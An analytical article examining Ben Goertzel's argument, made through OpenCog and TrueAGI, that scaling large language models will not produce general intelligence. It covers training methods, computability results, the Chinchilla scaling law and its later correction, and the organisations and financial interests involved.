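# Does general intelligence need new algorithms and knowledge representation, or is scaling deep learning enough? The case made by OpenCog and TrueAGI

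## The claim and the projects behind it

OpenCog is an open-source software project whose developers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can apply what it has learned to situations very different from any it has encountered. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training who has worked on AI since the 1990s, leads the project and a related company, TrueAGI. Most commercial AI now rests on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers have improved largely by making them bigger and training them for longer. Goertzel and his colleagues think this approach will not produce general intelligence. In their alternative, OpenCog Hyperon, several kinds of algorithm work on one shared body of explicit knowledge, and neural networks are only one component.

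### How a large language model is made and run

An LLM is a long series of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares them to knobs that set the strength of connections inside the network. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output is a probability for every token that could come next.

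Pretraining sets the network's parameters. The developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text and, at each position, compare its prediction with the token that follows. If the network gave the right token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when the network was certain of the right token and grows as p approaches zero. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the penalty, and the training program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Scaling, in its original sense, means running this procedure with more parameters, more text and more computation.

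A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or solve hard problems. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring program or a human judge rewards the better attempts, and training makes the rewarded sequences of tokens more probable. RL works best where a computer can check the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained that better pretraining makes every later step easier because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns from trial and error. This makes it hard to credit a gain to pretraining or later training alone.

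Once training ends, the developers normally freeze the parameters. The model generates text by producing one token, adding it to the text so far, and running again on the result. Many recent models write out pages of working before they answer, and the computation this takes is called inference compute. A harness is ordinary software around the model that passes text in, detects commands in the output such as "run this program", carries them out, and feeds the results back. It can also save notes and supply them in a later session, which gives a frozen model a kind of memory.

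### What "scale alone" can mean

People who argue over whether scale alone will produce AGI often mean different things by "scale alone". In the narrow sense, it means only more pretraining. A middle sense adds RL, which trains the model on problems, and inference compute, which lets it work on them for longer. The wide sense also includes the tools and memory that a harness supplies.

The answer can depend on which sense of "scaling" is meant. A model that can only write text may produce a faulty proof with no outside check, but the same model connected to a proof checker can find the fault and try again. The surrounding software can also have a large effect on test scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the system has to work out the goal for itself. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored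 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. Anyone who reports only the higher score as a result of "scaling" is using the word in its wide sense.

Goertzel's claim in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) covers interactive LLMs, products built by training them further, and hybrids that add other software, such as the mathematics engine Wolfram Alpha, so long as the LLM coordinates the parts and deals with the user. He excluded systems in which an LLM is one of several components and not the main one. He also excluded future LLMs with a radically new element, such as joint training with a large knowledge graph or a replacement for backpropagation. He conceded that the boundaries of the category are blurry. On a natural reading, it includes today's reasoning models, because RL as developers now use it still adjusts the same network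 by backpropagation.

Three years later, Goertzel gave more weight to what the harness contributes. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 interview, Shapira asked him what modern AI lacks, and he distinguished LLMs by themselves from the products built around them. He said that memory stores, code interpreters and formal verifiers already make up for some of the bare model's weaknesses, though adding them "doesn't go far enough". He also cited some 600,000 lines of leaked code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as evidence that scale alone does not account for what these products can do, and called much of the code "neural-symbolic hackery". This is a fair objection to the narrow view that scaling alone is enough. But if such a product reaches general intelligence, his 2023 claim will still be wrong, because he claimed then that a system led by an LLM with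 tools attached would fall short.

### What Goertzel means by AGI

Goertzel did much to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence". He used it as the title of a volume of research papers that Springer published in 2005, after discussions with several contributors, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. As Goertzel notes, it later emerged that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on AI and nanotechnology.

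He does not offer a sharp definition of AGI and does not think the field needs one, since biologists work without an agreed definition of life. He uses the term for a system whose abilities are not tied to a highly specific set of tasks, which generalises what it has learned to contexts "qualitatively very different" from those it has seen, and which interprets its task flexibly in light of the wider world. He does not require unlimited generality, since humans lack it and so will any machine with finite resources.

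He also coined the term "human-capable AGI" for the kind of system his argument is about, one at least as good as people in every major aspect of human intelligence and perhaps far better in some. He preferred this to "human-level" because a machine that matched people in every aspect would almost certainly exceed them in some, as calculators already do in arithmetic.

He contrasts this with what he calls closed-scope AI. He says an LLM has a broader range of abilities than any one person, but only within the kinds of tasks that have examples on the Internet. This description is slightly out of date, since RL now gives models practice that nobody posted online. The underlying question is still whether a system can go beyond what it trained on, wherever that material came from.

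The distinction rests on what Goertzel in 2014 called the core AGI hypothesis, that building a system with broad scope and strong generalisation is a different kind of undertaking from building a narrower one. He acknowledges that AI researchers are far from agreeing on it. If generality instead comes by degrees, there is less reason to expect a method that keeps broadening a system's abilities to hit a barrier.

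Others use different standards for AGI. In his R&D World remarks, Brockman described an AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer, though its performance would remain uneven. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, he said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed that neither statement included a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. A system could fit Brockman's description and still be closed-scope in Goertzel's sense, so Brockman and Goertzel could agree on what the system can do but disagree on whether AGI exists.

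### Four claims of increasing strength

The OpenCog position is easier to assess as four separate claims.

1. Scaling LLMs will not reach human-capable AGI with any amount of compute that people can realistically build.
2. Reaching it requires new algorithms.
3. Those algorithms must share an explicit store of knowledge that the system can itself modify.
4. OpenCog Hyperon is such a system, and a workable route to AGI.

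Accepting one of these does not commit anyone to the next.

Goertzel limits the first claim to what scaling can achieve on available machines, leaving aside what an unlimited computer could do. He has since presented the conclusion as settled, saying in a conference announcement from the AGI Society (2026) that "serious AGI researchers understand" that scaling LLMs will not suffice. Brockman's remarks show that not everyone in the field agrees. Transformer surveyed the sceptics and found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

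The second claim also has sympathizers well outside OpenCog. Before he left Meta, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun said that scaling LLMs would not be enough for human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the field is back in an age of research, only with bigger computers. The alternatives that Transformer describes include pure RL and world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will behave. Neither requires a store like OpenCog's. Remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are weaker evidence. In the words Marcus quotes in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Altman bets that someone will find an architecture that is as large an advance as the transformer was, the network design behind today's LLMs. Marcus treats him as a convert, but Altman could expect such an architecture and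 still believe AGI is possible without it.

"New" in the second claim means new to the standard LLM recipe. Goertzel told Shapira that the ideas AGI needs mostly exist already in the history of AI, and that the work is to integrate them. He made a partial exception for learning after deployment. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on new material, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and he thinks the solution is a better learning algorithm, not more computation.

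His own research shows that the second claim is separate from the third. Besides Hyperon, he is backing FabricPC, a framework for training neural networks by predictive coding instead of backpropagation. In predictive coding, each part of a network adjusts itself to reduce its local prediction errors. He hopes this will let a model update its parameters while in use. That would be a new algorithm, but it could succeed without an explicit store of knowledge. The third claim therefore needs a separate argument, and Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) sketch one in *OpenCog Hyperon*. They argue that a system can reason about its own rules and procedures only if they are in the same store as its facts, in a form it can inspect and rewrite. In Hyperon, the store is the Atomspace and the language for rewriting it is MeTTa.

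The fourth claim is about one system, Hyperon. Goertzel and his co-authors wrote that they believe Hyperon has the breadth and complexity for human-level AGI, but granted in the same document that the versions then running lacked many aspects of intelligence found in an ordinary one-year-old. Someone could accept that AGI needs a shared, self-modifying store and still think a different design would work better. Even if Hyperon failed completely, that would not weaken the case against scaling.

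Goertzel still expects human-level AGI around 2029, give or take a few years. He sees LLMs as a valuable part of it, a "knowledge oracle" that the main reasoning process would consult.

### From Webmind to Hyperon

The design goes back to the late 1990s and Webmind, a company where Goertzel was chief technology officer, according to Rise of AI's *Dr. Benjamin Goertzel*. Webmind aimed to spread many pattern-recognising software agents across the Internet. Goertzel says the infrastructure of the time could not support this.

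Webmind's successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, kept the same philosophy but reorganized the software. Webmind had cycled through agents, each of which carried out its own functions. Novamente put the knowledge into one central graph, the first Atomspace, and cycled through processes that acted on it: logical reasoning, the evolution of small programs, and the allocation of attention. This design suited ordinary computers, which separate memory from the processor. Novamente led to research papers and a few practical deployments, mainly in language processing and signal analysis.

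In 2008 the team released significant portions of Novamente as open source under the name OpenCog. The name reflected the team's ambition to attract a large community of contributors, but Goertzel says that they "pretty much failed" at this. He blames software that was hard to use, a lack of simple demonstrations, and the unpopularity of AGI as a research goal at the time.

OpenCog was also much slower than neural software, so the combination ran inefficiently when Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to Torch, a deep learning library. Around 2020 several developers began to consider rebuilding the system almost from scratch. The new system became Hyperon, and the older software was renamed OpenCog Classic. In 2023 the team aimed to have an alpha version around the end of March 2024. The ASI Alliance, a group of blockchain projects that Goertzel heads, has since announced Hyperon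 Alpha 1. In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that three years' work had produced a scalable infrastructure that "now basically works", and that his team was re-implementing two decades of earlier prototypes on it. The fourth claim is therefore about a system whose main components are still being moved to new infrastructure.

### The organisations and their interests

Goertzel holds an official position in nearly every organization involved. The table draws on the Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel*, the AGI Society's *Leadership & Board*, and DL Research's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, an interview that reads as promotion. The OpenBGI entry relies on what he told Shapira.

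| Organisation | Part in the work | Goertzel's office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCog Foundation | Foundation for the open-source project | Chairman |
| TrueAGI | Company applying Hyperon to the needs of businesses | Head |
| SingularityNET | Blockchain-based AI platform; with TrueAGI, the base of most Hyperon developers | Founder, chief executive and chief scientist |
| ASI Alliance | Merger of SingularityNET with other blockchain projects | Chief executive |
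| AGI Society | Nonprofit behind the annual AGI conference | Chair of the board |
| OpenBGI | New venture to develop Hyperon and predictive coding, with a for-profit and a nonprofit arm | Leading its launch |

The 2023 Hyperon paper discloses that several of its authors are involved in TrueAGI. A sister company, Zarqa, aims to improve LLMs with Hyperon. The larger financial interest is probably the ASI token, a cryptocurrency descended from one that SingularityNET launched in 2017. Shapira put its market value at $541 million on the day of the interview. The alliance is building a new blockchain with MeTTa as its contract language. Goertzel described how a customer might pay $500 a month for an assistant from OpenBGI, which the system would convert into ASI tokens. Token holders therefore stand to gain if people come to believe that Hyperon is the way to AGI, and also if they buy products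 built on it.

The AGI Society is a more mixed case. It is a registered nonprofit that Goertzel has chaired since its first board formed in 2011, according to the AGI Society's *Governance*. Its board includes researchers with their own programmes, such as Marcus Hutter, known for a mathematical theory of universal intelligence, and its 2026 conference programme listed a speaker from Google DeepMind. But the conference announcement gave SingularityNET as the press contact and advertised a Hyperon Prize for the best student paper and an Investor Day. The society's chairman has a competing product when it judges whether a rival's model counts as AGI, though Brockman and Huang, whose claims it was examining, have far more money at stake in the opposite answer.

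## The argument that scaling language models will not reach general intelligence

Goertzel made his case against scaling in *Generative AI vs. AGI* in September 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. The case can be stated as four premises and a conclusion, though he did not write it as a formal argument.

1. An LLM has a closed scope. It can do the kinds of task that its training material exemplifies, and little beyond them.
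2. Broad intelligence that generalises strongly differs in kind from narrower intelligence, so widening an LLM's scope does not turn it into AGI.
3. Human intelligence comes from several kinds of memory and learning that constantly interact, and LLMs lack most of them.
4. Attaching other software to an LLM does not cure this, because the trouble lies in how the LLM represents knowledge.

Therefore, with any compute that people can realistically obtain, incremental improvement of LLMs will not produce human-capable AGI.

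The argument depends heavily on its premise about knowledge. Goertzel describes an LLM as a huge repository of special cases, with weights that determine which earlier case is relevant to the present one. He thinks people store abstractions and form new kinds of representation as they need them, whereas a system that stores cases can only recycle what it has seen. He accepts that transformers sometimes form internal representations, as Othello-GPT did of the board when it learned from records of Othello games, but says they need a great deal of repetitive data to do so. His objection is therefore about efficiency, and "repository of special cases" is an overstatement.

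He avoided resting the argument on particular failures. When he and his colleagues asked Meta's Llama model for modern classical music "not by the great Steve Reich", two of its five suggestions were by Steve Reich. He expected faults like this to disappear as models improved, and said he was interested in the pattern of successes and confusions across the whole class of systems. This keeps the argument from going out of date with every new model, but makes it harder to say what evidence would count against it.

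### What would prove him wrong

His claim covers any system in which an LLM has the central role, so the clearest refutation would be a human-level AGI built around an LLM and trained by backpropagation on affordable hardware. If Hyperon reached AGI with an LLM as just one of its parts, that would not refute him.

Goertzel lists several changes to LLMs that he regards as modest: updating the network's weights as new data arrives, connecting it to an external memory, letting it decide when to read and write that memory, and sharing a knowledge graph between the LLM and its tools. If changes like these produced AGI, his argument would fail by his own criteria. But he also says that deeply integrating long-term memory would take researchers "well beyond LLMs in their current form". A defender of his argument could therefore call such a system an improved LLM if it failed and a new architecture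 if it succeeded. Deciding in advance whether the LLM is the main contributor and coordinator, which is the test in his definition, would prevent this.

Today's reasoning models pass that test. *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), a survey for the AGI conference, classes OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid because it combines a neural network with a structured reasoning process. But the LLM itself writes the chain of reasoning, so the argument against scaling still applies to o3.

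The remaining difficulty is that his definition doesn't specify how much compute is "realizable", or by when. The absence of AGI so far does not prove him right, since a believer in scaling can always argue that another tenfold increase in compute is needed.

He did describe a smaller milestone, based on a program he and his colleagues had built to help advertisers find background music. The program used an LLM to translate their requests into terms a music search engine could use. He said most of the general intelligence in it belonged to the people who had worked out how to fit the pieces together. If an LLM could design such an application from a one-sentence request, that would be a step towards human-capable AGI, at least in app design. He thought upgrades to existing LLMs might or might not achieve this. Programming agents now routinely build small applications from short descriptions,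 which is the more favourable of the two outcomes he considered possible, though still far from the general ability he has in mind.

### How closed is the scope?

Goertzel supports the closed-scope premise with a historical comparison. He argues that the Internet now covers many tasks that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago, and that in fifty years it will contain things nobody can yet conceive. By this reasoning, an LLM trained only on the writing of 1923 would not have arrived at the science of 2023.

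The argument compares LLMs with humanity as a whole, which had a century, billions of people and the ability to run experiments. Goertzel says it is unclear how an LLM compares with one person on abstract mathematical measures of intelligence, and that only the comparison with the human collective is clear. He claims elsewhere that individuals also adapt far better than LLMs. He needs to establish that claim, because human-capable AGI is measured against what individual people can do.

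A scope as wide as the Internet might also be wide enough for most purposes. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed judging human-level AI by whether it could do most of the jobs people do for pay. Goertzel concedes that by this sort of criterion, an LLM system with somewhat better grounding in reality and the right interfaces could come "quite close" to human-capable AGI. Someone mainly concerned with AI's effect on employment could therefore accept his whole argument and still expect LLMs to bring about most of the change. His premise matters more for work that has few precedents, such as opening a new branch of science.

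Reinforcement learning raises a different objection, because it gives a system experience that no text contains. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues like Goertzel that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, but his own examples strongly support this objection. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned without any human games, so it was not limited by the range of examples that people had supplied. It played about 196 million games against itself, which Sublime equates to about 44,750 years of human play, and found moves that surprised the best players.

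Sublime's account of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, supports the opposite conclusion. AlphaStar beat top players after learning from human games and then from self-play. But its first version could play only one of the game's three factions and only on maps it knew, while even weak human players can easily switch to a new map. Both programs practised a single game, and developers now train LLMs by RL on a much wider range of problems, so neither result settles how far an LLM's skills will transfer. They do show that RL can take a program beyond human examples without enabling it to handle situations outside its training.

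### Potapov's spaceship

Alexey Potapov, Goertzel's collaborator on OpenCog, suggested a test that a closed-scope system should fail. The system would be given basic information about spaceships and gravity, but no examples of a gravitational manoeuvre, and would have to work out how one works.

In such a manoeuvre, a spacecraft uses a planet's gravity to change its speed. In the simplest case, the craft and the planet move towards each other, the craft at speed v and the planet at speed u, both measured relative to the Sun. Seen from the planet, the craft arrives at v + u. Gravity swings it around, and it leaves in the opposite direction at the same speed. The planet is also moving in that direction at u, so relative to the Sun the craft now travels at v + 2u. Working this out requires combining gravity, the planet's motion and a change in point of view.

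Potapov contrasts this with the novelties that image generators produce easily, such as a cat-dragon or neon pink grass. A network can make those by blending visual features, even if it has never seen the result. Goertzel extends the point to LLMs. He thinks they combine the surface aspects of concepts without a model of how the things those concepts describe behave.

The example involves the right kind of ability, but it is hard to use as a test. Textbooks and websites explain gravitational manoeuvres, so an LLM that describes one correctly may be recalling the explanation. A fair test would remove every account of the manoeuvre from the training data but keep the physics, or pose a problem with the same structure in an invented world. If the LLM failed, it should be compared with a good physicist, because most people who know the basic facts about gravity would probably not discover the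 manoeuvre either. Potapov predicted what neural networks cannot do, but the example itself is not evidence that he is right.

### Does general intelligence differ in kind?

Even if LLMs have a limited scope, developers could keep widening it, unless the core AGI hypothesis is right and general intelligence is different in kind. Goertzel reports that most researchers in the older AGI community have worked from some version of this hypothesis, while those who came to the subject through deep learning tend to expect step-by-step progress.

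He also says that humans are themselves biased towards certain problems and that real systems may vary in how general they are. These statements seem to conflict with a sharp divide, but they are compatible with the hypothesis, since water also warms gradually before it boils. He still needs a reason to think that a threshold exists and that LLMs are below it, which the hypothesis does not provide.

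His record of predictions is also a reason for some caution. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had shown how to achieve abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely "subsymbolic" approach, where symbols have to emerge from lower-level processes. In 2023 he acknowledged that part of this was no longer true, because LLMs process complex language quite well. He added that no principled argument had ruled out what LLMs could do by then, and that most researchers' intuitions had been too pessimistic. The intuition that there is a difference in kind could be mistaken in the same way.

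### The comparison with the human mind

Goertzel gives a more specific account of what LLMs lack by using the Standard Model of Mind, a synthesis that John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published in 2017. It describes a mind as a set of modules with distinct functions. Working memory holds the information currently in use, declarative memory holds facts and concepts, and procedural memory holds skills. Other modules handle perception and movement.

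These modules interact in a cycle that repeats about every 50 milliseconds in humans. In each cycle, procedural memory selects one action, which changes what is in working memory. The action might retrieve a fact, take a step in an argument or start a movement. Planning and language need no special modules because they arise from long sequences of these cycles. Learning happens throughout, as a side effect of whatever the mind is doing.

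Goertzel compares LLMs with this model part by part and finds them deficient in most respects, including memory for events, planning and self-understanding. He says multi-step reasoning requires repeated exchanges between working memory and long-term memory, in ways that "appear fundamentally beyond" LLMs. This claim has held up poorly, because reasoning models write intermediate results into their own input, draw on them again, and now solve much longer problems than the models of 2023 could. An LLM in a harness even has something like the cognitive cycle, in which it reads the current state, chooses an action and receives the result. It usually lacks the continuous learning in Goertzel's model, because its parameters stay fixed.

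Even a complete list of differences from the human mind would not show that LLMs cannot match human abilities, since a different architecture might produce the same abilities. Goertzel's own account partly supports this point. He attributes the brain's organisation to the particular demands of human evolution, such as keeping a body alive, raising children and communicating face to face, and he does not think AGI must be human-like. The comparison is more useful as a list of functions that a system with human abilities must perform, whatever its parts.

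He could answer that the burden of proof is on those who expect LLMs to perform them. He says there is no plausible explanation of how adding plug-ins and external memories to LLMs would cover every aspect of human thought. He contrasts this with a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu, in which an LLM would supply patterns to a second module that searches for concise explanations of them. The lack of a plausible explanation is a sensible reason to fund other approaches, but LLMs acquired their existing abilities without anyone having a good explanation in advance.

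### What the mathematics does and does not rule out

Goertzel also cites mathematical work on what transformers can compute. A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention scores how relevant the other positions in the text are to the current one, then averages the information at those positions, weighted by the scores. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) asked whether such a network could perform two simple tasks on inputs of any length. The first, called PARITY, is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, which is equivalent to working out whether a statement is true after a long series of "nots". The second is to check that round and square brackets close in the right order, a simple model of the nesting found in grammar.

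The proof for PARITY relies on the fact that changing any one digit changes the correct answer. But in a network with fixed parameters that averages over n positions, changing one earlier digit alters the final internal state by an amount of order 1/n. As strings get longer, the network's states for an odd string and an even string that differ by one digit become almost identical, and its predictions approach chance. On brackets, its error stays above the best possible by some fixed amount. Hahn proved a stronger result for "hard" attention, where each attention unit looks only at the position with the highest score. In such a network, a small share of the input can be set so that the output depends on only a constant number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is.

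These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. For any fixed maximum length, there is a transformer that gets every input up to that length right, although it may need more layers, more attention units or larger parameters as the maximum rises. Hahn therefore warned that the results may not be conclusive for real systems. The theorems also assume that the network does not write out intermediate steps. As Hahn notes, Pérez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a transformer with hard attention and no limit on its intermediate output can emulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Reasoning models are closer to this setting. To solve PARITY, a model can write down the running answer after each digit, so each step depends only on the previous answer and the next digit.

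Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, reached a similar result with an existing LLM. A model that reads a limited amount of text has only finitely many possible inputs. If it always responds to the same input in the same way, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, which cannot carry out every algorithm. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory it could read and write, and showed that the combination exactly simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. He used a set of prompts as the program and did not change the model's parameters.

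*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, a follow-up from October 2024, criticises this construction because it needs extra software to interpret the data passing between model and memory. It claims that autoregressive models, which generate text by feeding their own output back as input, are computationally universal.

Hahn's limits and Schuurmans's construction have little bearing on learning. A laptop is also universal, in the sense that it can run any program that fits in its memory, but somebody has to write the program. Schuurmans wrote the prompts in his experiment, and the model carried them out. Learning means using a limited number of examples to find a suitable program that also works on new cases. Some setting of a transformer's parameters might make it an excellent physicist, yet training on the available data might never find that setting.

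The same distinction weakens Goertzel's comparison of LLMs with logical reasoning and genetic programming. He says that LLMs in ordinary use are not "computationally universal learning machines" in the sense that those two methods are. But the universality of those methods concerns which programs they can express, not how long they would take to find a good one. Goertzel himself calls the link between these theorems and the practical failures of LLMs "fairly indirect", since most of the tasks LLMs failed at require much less than a universal computer. Neither the theorems nor Schuurmans's result settles whether his conclusion is right.

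### The restatements of 2026

By 2026 Goertzel was presenting the disagreement more explicitly as one about efficiency. In their interview, Shapira asked him about the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods able to exploit more computation are the most effective in the long run. Goertzel agreed that AGI needs large-scale computation but rejected the stronger claim that scale is all it needs: "You can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems." As an example, he said that in Sutton's own recent work, RL at a larger scale still suffers from catastrophic forgetting. He added that researchers would probably need large machines even to test better learning algorithms.

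In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel grants that next-token prediction could in theory lead to superhuman general intelligence "given unlimited resources", but denies that it will with the resources we have.

The theory of prediction explains why he can make this concession. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict how any sequence continues. It takes every program that would reproduce the sequence so far, gives each one half the weight of a program one bit shorter, and combines their weighted predictions of what comes next. A predictor like this would discover whatever regularities had generated a text, including the laws of physics if the text depended on them. But the number of possible programs doubles with each added bit, and no computer can carry out the full calculation even in principle. The practical question is how closely a transformer can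 learn to approximate this predictor with the data and compute available.

Bennett similarly concedes that scale will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He thinks the main obstacles are the amounts of data and energy that current methods consume. He argues that models like GPT-4 will always struggle with novelty because, by definition, we have few examples of anything novel. That does not follow, because a problem can be new as a whole and still consist of familiar parts. LLMs can also learn a new kind of task from a few examples in a prompt, an ability Goertzel listed among their strengths in 2023. A system that needs huge amounts of data in training may therefore need much less for a new task afterwards.

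In the OpenBGI post, Goertzel also argues that returns from scaling have flattened over the last two generations of models, so that ten times the training compute now produces roughly a twofold improvement on benchmarks. He gives no source. A process that doubled performance with every tenfold increase in compute could continue at that rate indefinitely, so to establish flattening, he would need evidence that the same increase used to produce a larger improvement. He also cites the departure of senior researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, but they may have left for other reasons.

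He then lists what he thinks AGI requires, including lasting structured memory, reasoning that can inspect its own steps, and a way to allocate attention among goals. He says these needs are not specific to any one design, but they match the Hyperon components he lists a few paragraphs later. The post's purpose is to recruit people and investors to build on those components.

A commenter on the post questioned whether the reasoning machinery has to be internal. The commenter pointed out that Claude Code already writes down its plans and programs, runs them, checks the results and revises them, much as people do when a problem is too hard to solve in their heads. If this way of working keeps improving, an LLM-led system could acquire some of the abilities on Goertzel's list without the architecture he thinks they require.

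## What scaling delivers, and how much of recent progress is due to it

Before they pay for scaling, developers can predict part of what it will deliver by using a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

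### What the scaling law predicts

The law has this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss at the end of pretraining, which is the average penalty −log p per token, using natural logarithms. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

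The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives the loss that the law predicts for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data. It also gives the predictions from a later correction to the constants. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

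| Part of the loss | Chinchilla, published constants | Ten times both, published constants | Chinchilla, corrected constants | Ten times both, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.937 | 1.814 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

With the published constants, the loss falls from about 1.94 to about 1.81. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so this improvement would take a hundred times as much computation. The typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. Small gains per token multiply over a long text, so over 1,000 tokens the larger model would give the actual text a probability about 10^53 times higher.

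Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), at the research group Epoch AI, made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from a published chart and fitted the equation again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the predictions worse still. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the same hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.09 instead of 0.12. The corrected floor of 1.817 is slightly above the 1.814 that the published constants predict for the larger model, so under the corrected constants no amount of scaling could reach that loss. The difference is well within the margin of error for E, so little can be concluded from the exact floor.

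In practice, researchers use the law to divide a fixed compute budget C between model size N and data D. If C = cND, where c is a constant, then D = C/(cN), and the loss depends only on N. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a). When α and β are about equal, a is about one half, so with four times the compute, the model should be twice as large and trained on twice as much text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same result and shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters then stays nearly constant as compute grows.

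The correction changed the constants more than it changed this conclusion. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with their other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent *a*. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. In June 2026, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* again recovered the data from the chart and found an interval more than forty times wider, centred on 0.50.

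Goertzel claims that returns from scaling have flattened. Under the law, with the corrected exponents and the best division of compute, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Each increase therefore lowers the loss by a smaller amount than the one before, so evidence of flattening would have to be a result worse than the law predicts.

### Why lower loss does not settle the question

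The L in the equation is the final pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text like its training data. Goertzel asks about problems that differ in kind from that data, so his question would remain open even if a scaling law held perfectly over any range of compute.

This is partly because L is an average. Suppose that one token in a million depends on an unfamiliar kind of reasoning, and that a better model cuts the penalty on those tokens from 10 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.000009, so the curve would look the same whether or not the model had learned to reason in this way. Problems that never occur in the training mixture don't count toward the average.

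The constants also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that the rule of scaling parameters and tokens equally holds across datasets, but that the best ratio between them varies considerably. Its researchers had to fit new constants for C4, a large collection of web text. If the law needs new constants when developers switch from one collection of web text to another, it cannot be used to predict much about success in a scientific field that does not yet exist.

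Theoretical work on the scaling side has the same limit. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) proves results about generalisation in the statistical sense, from the training text to further text on the same prediction task. Goertzel could accept these results without changing his mind, although the paper's title appears to contradict him.

Still, lower loss has brought broader abilities in practice. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Nobody had trained it specifically for most of these tests, but they resemble material on the Internet. The results therefore show that better prediction improves performance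 widely within a closed scope, but not whether it does so outside that scope.

### Sutton's general case for scale

The best general argument for scaling is historical. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases its thesis about general methods on seventy years of AI research. Sutton's explanation is that the computers available hardly change during a single research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile, computation becomes much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the specialised one.

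Sutton gives four main examples. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In Go, programs that combined search with learning from self-play had similar success twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep learning displaced methods built around edges and other hand-chosen features.

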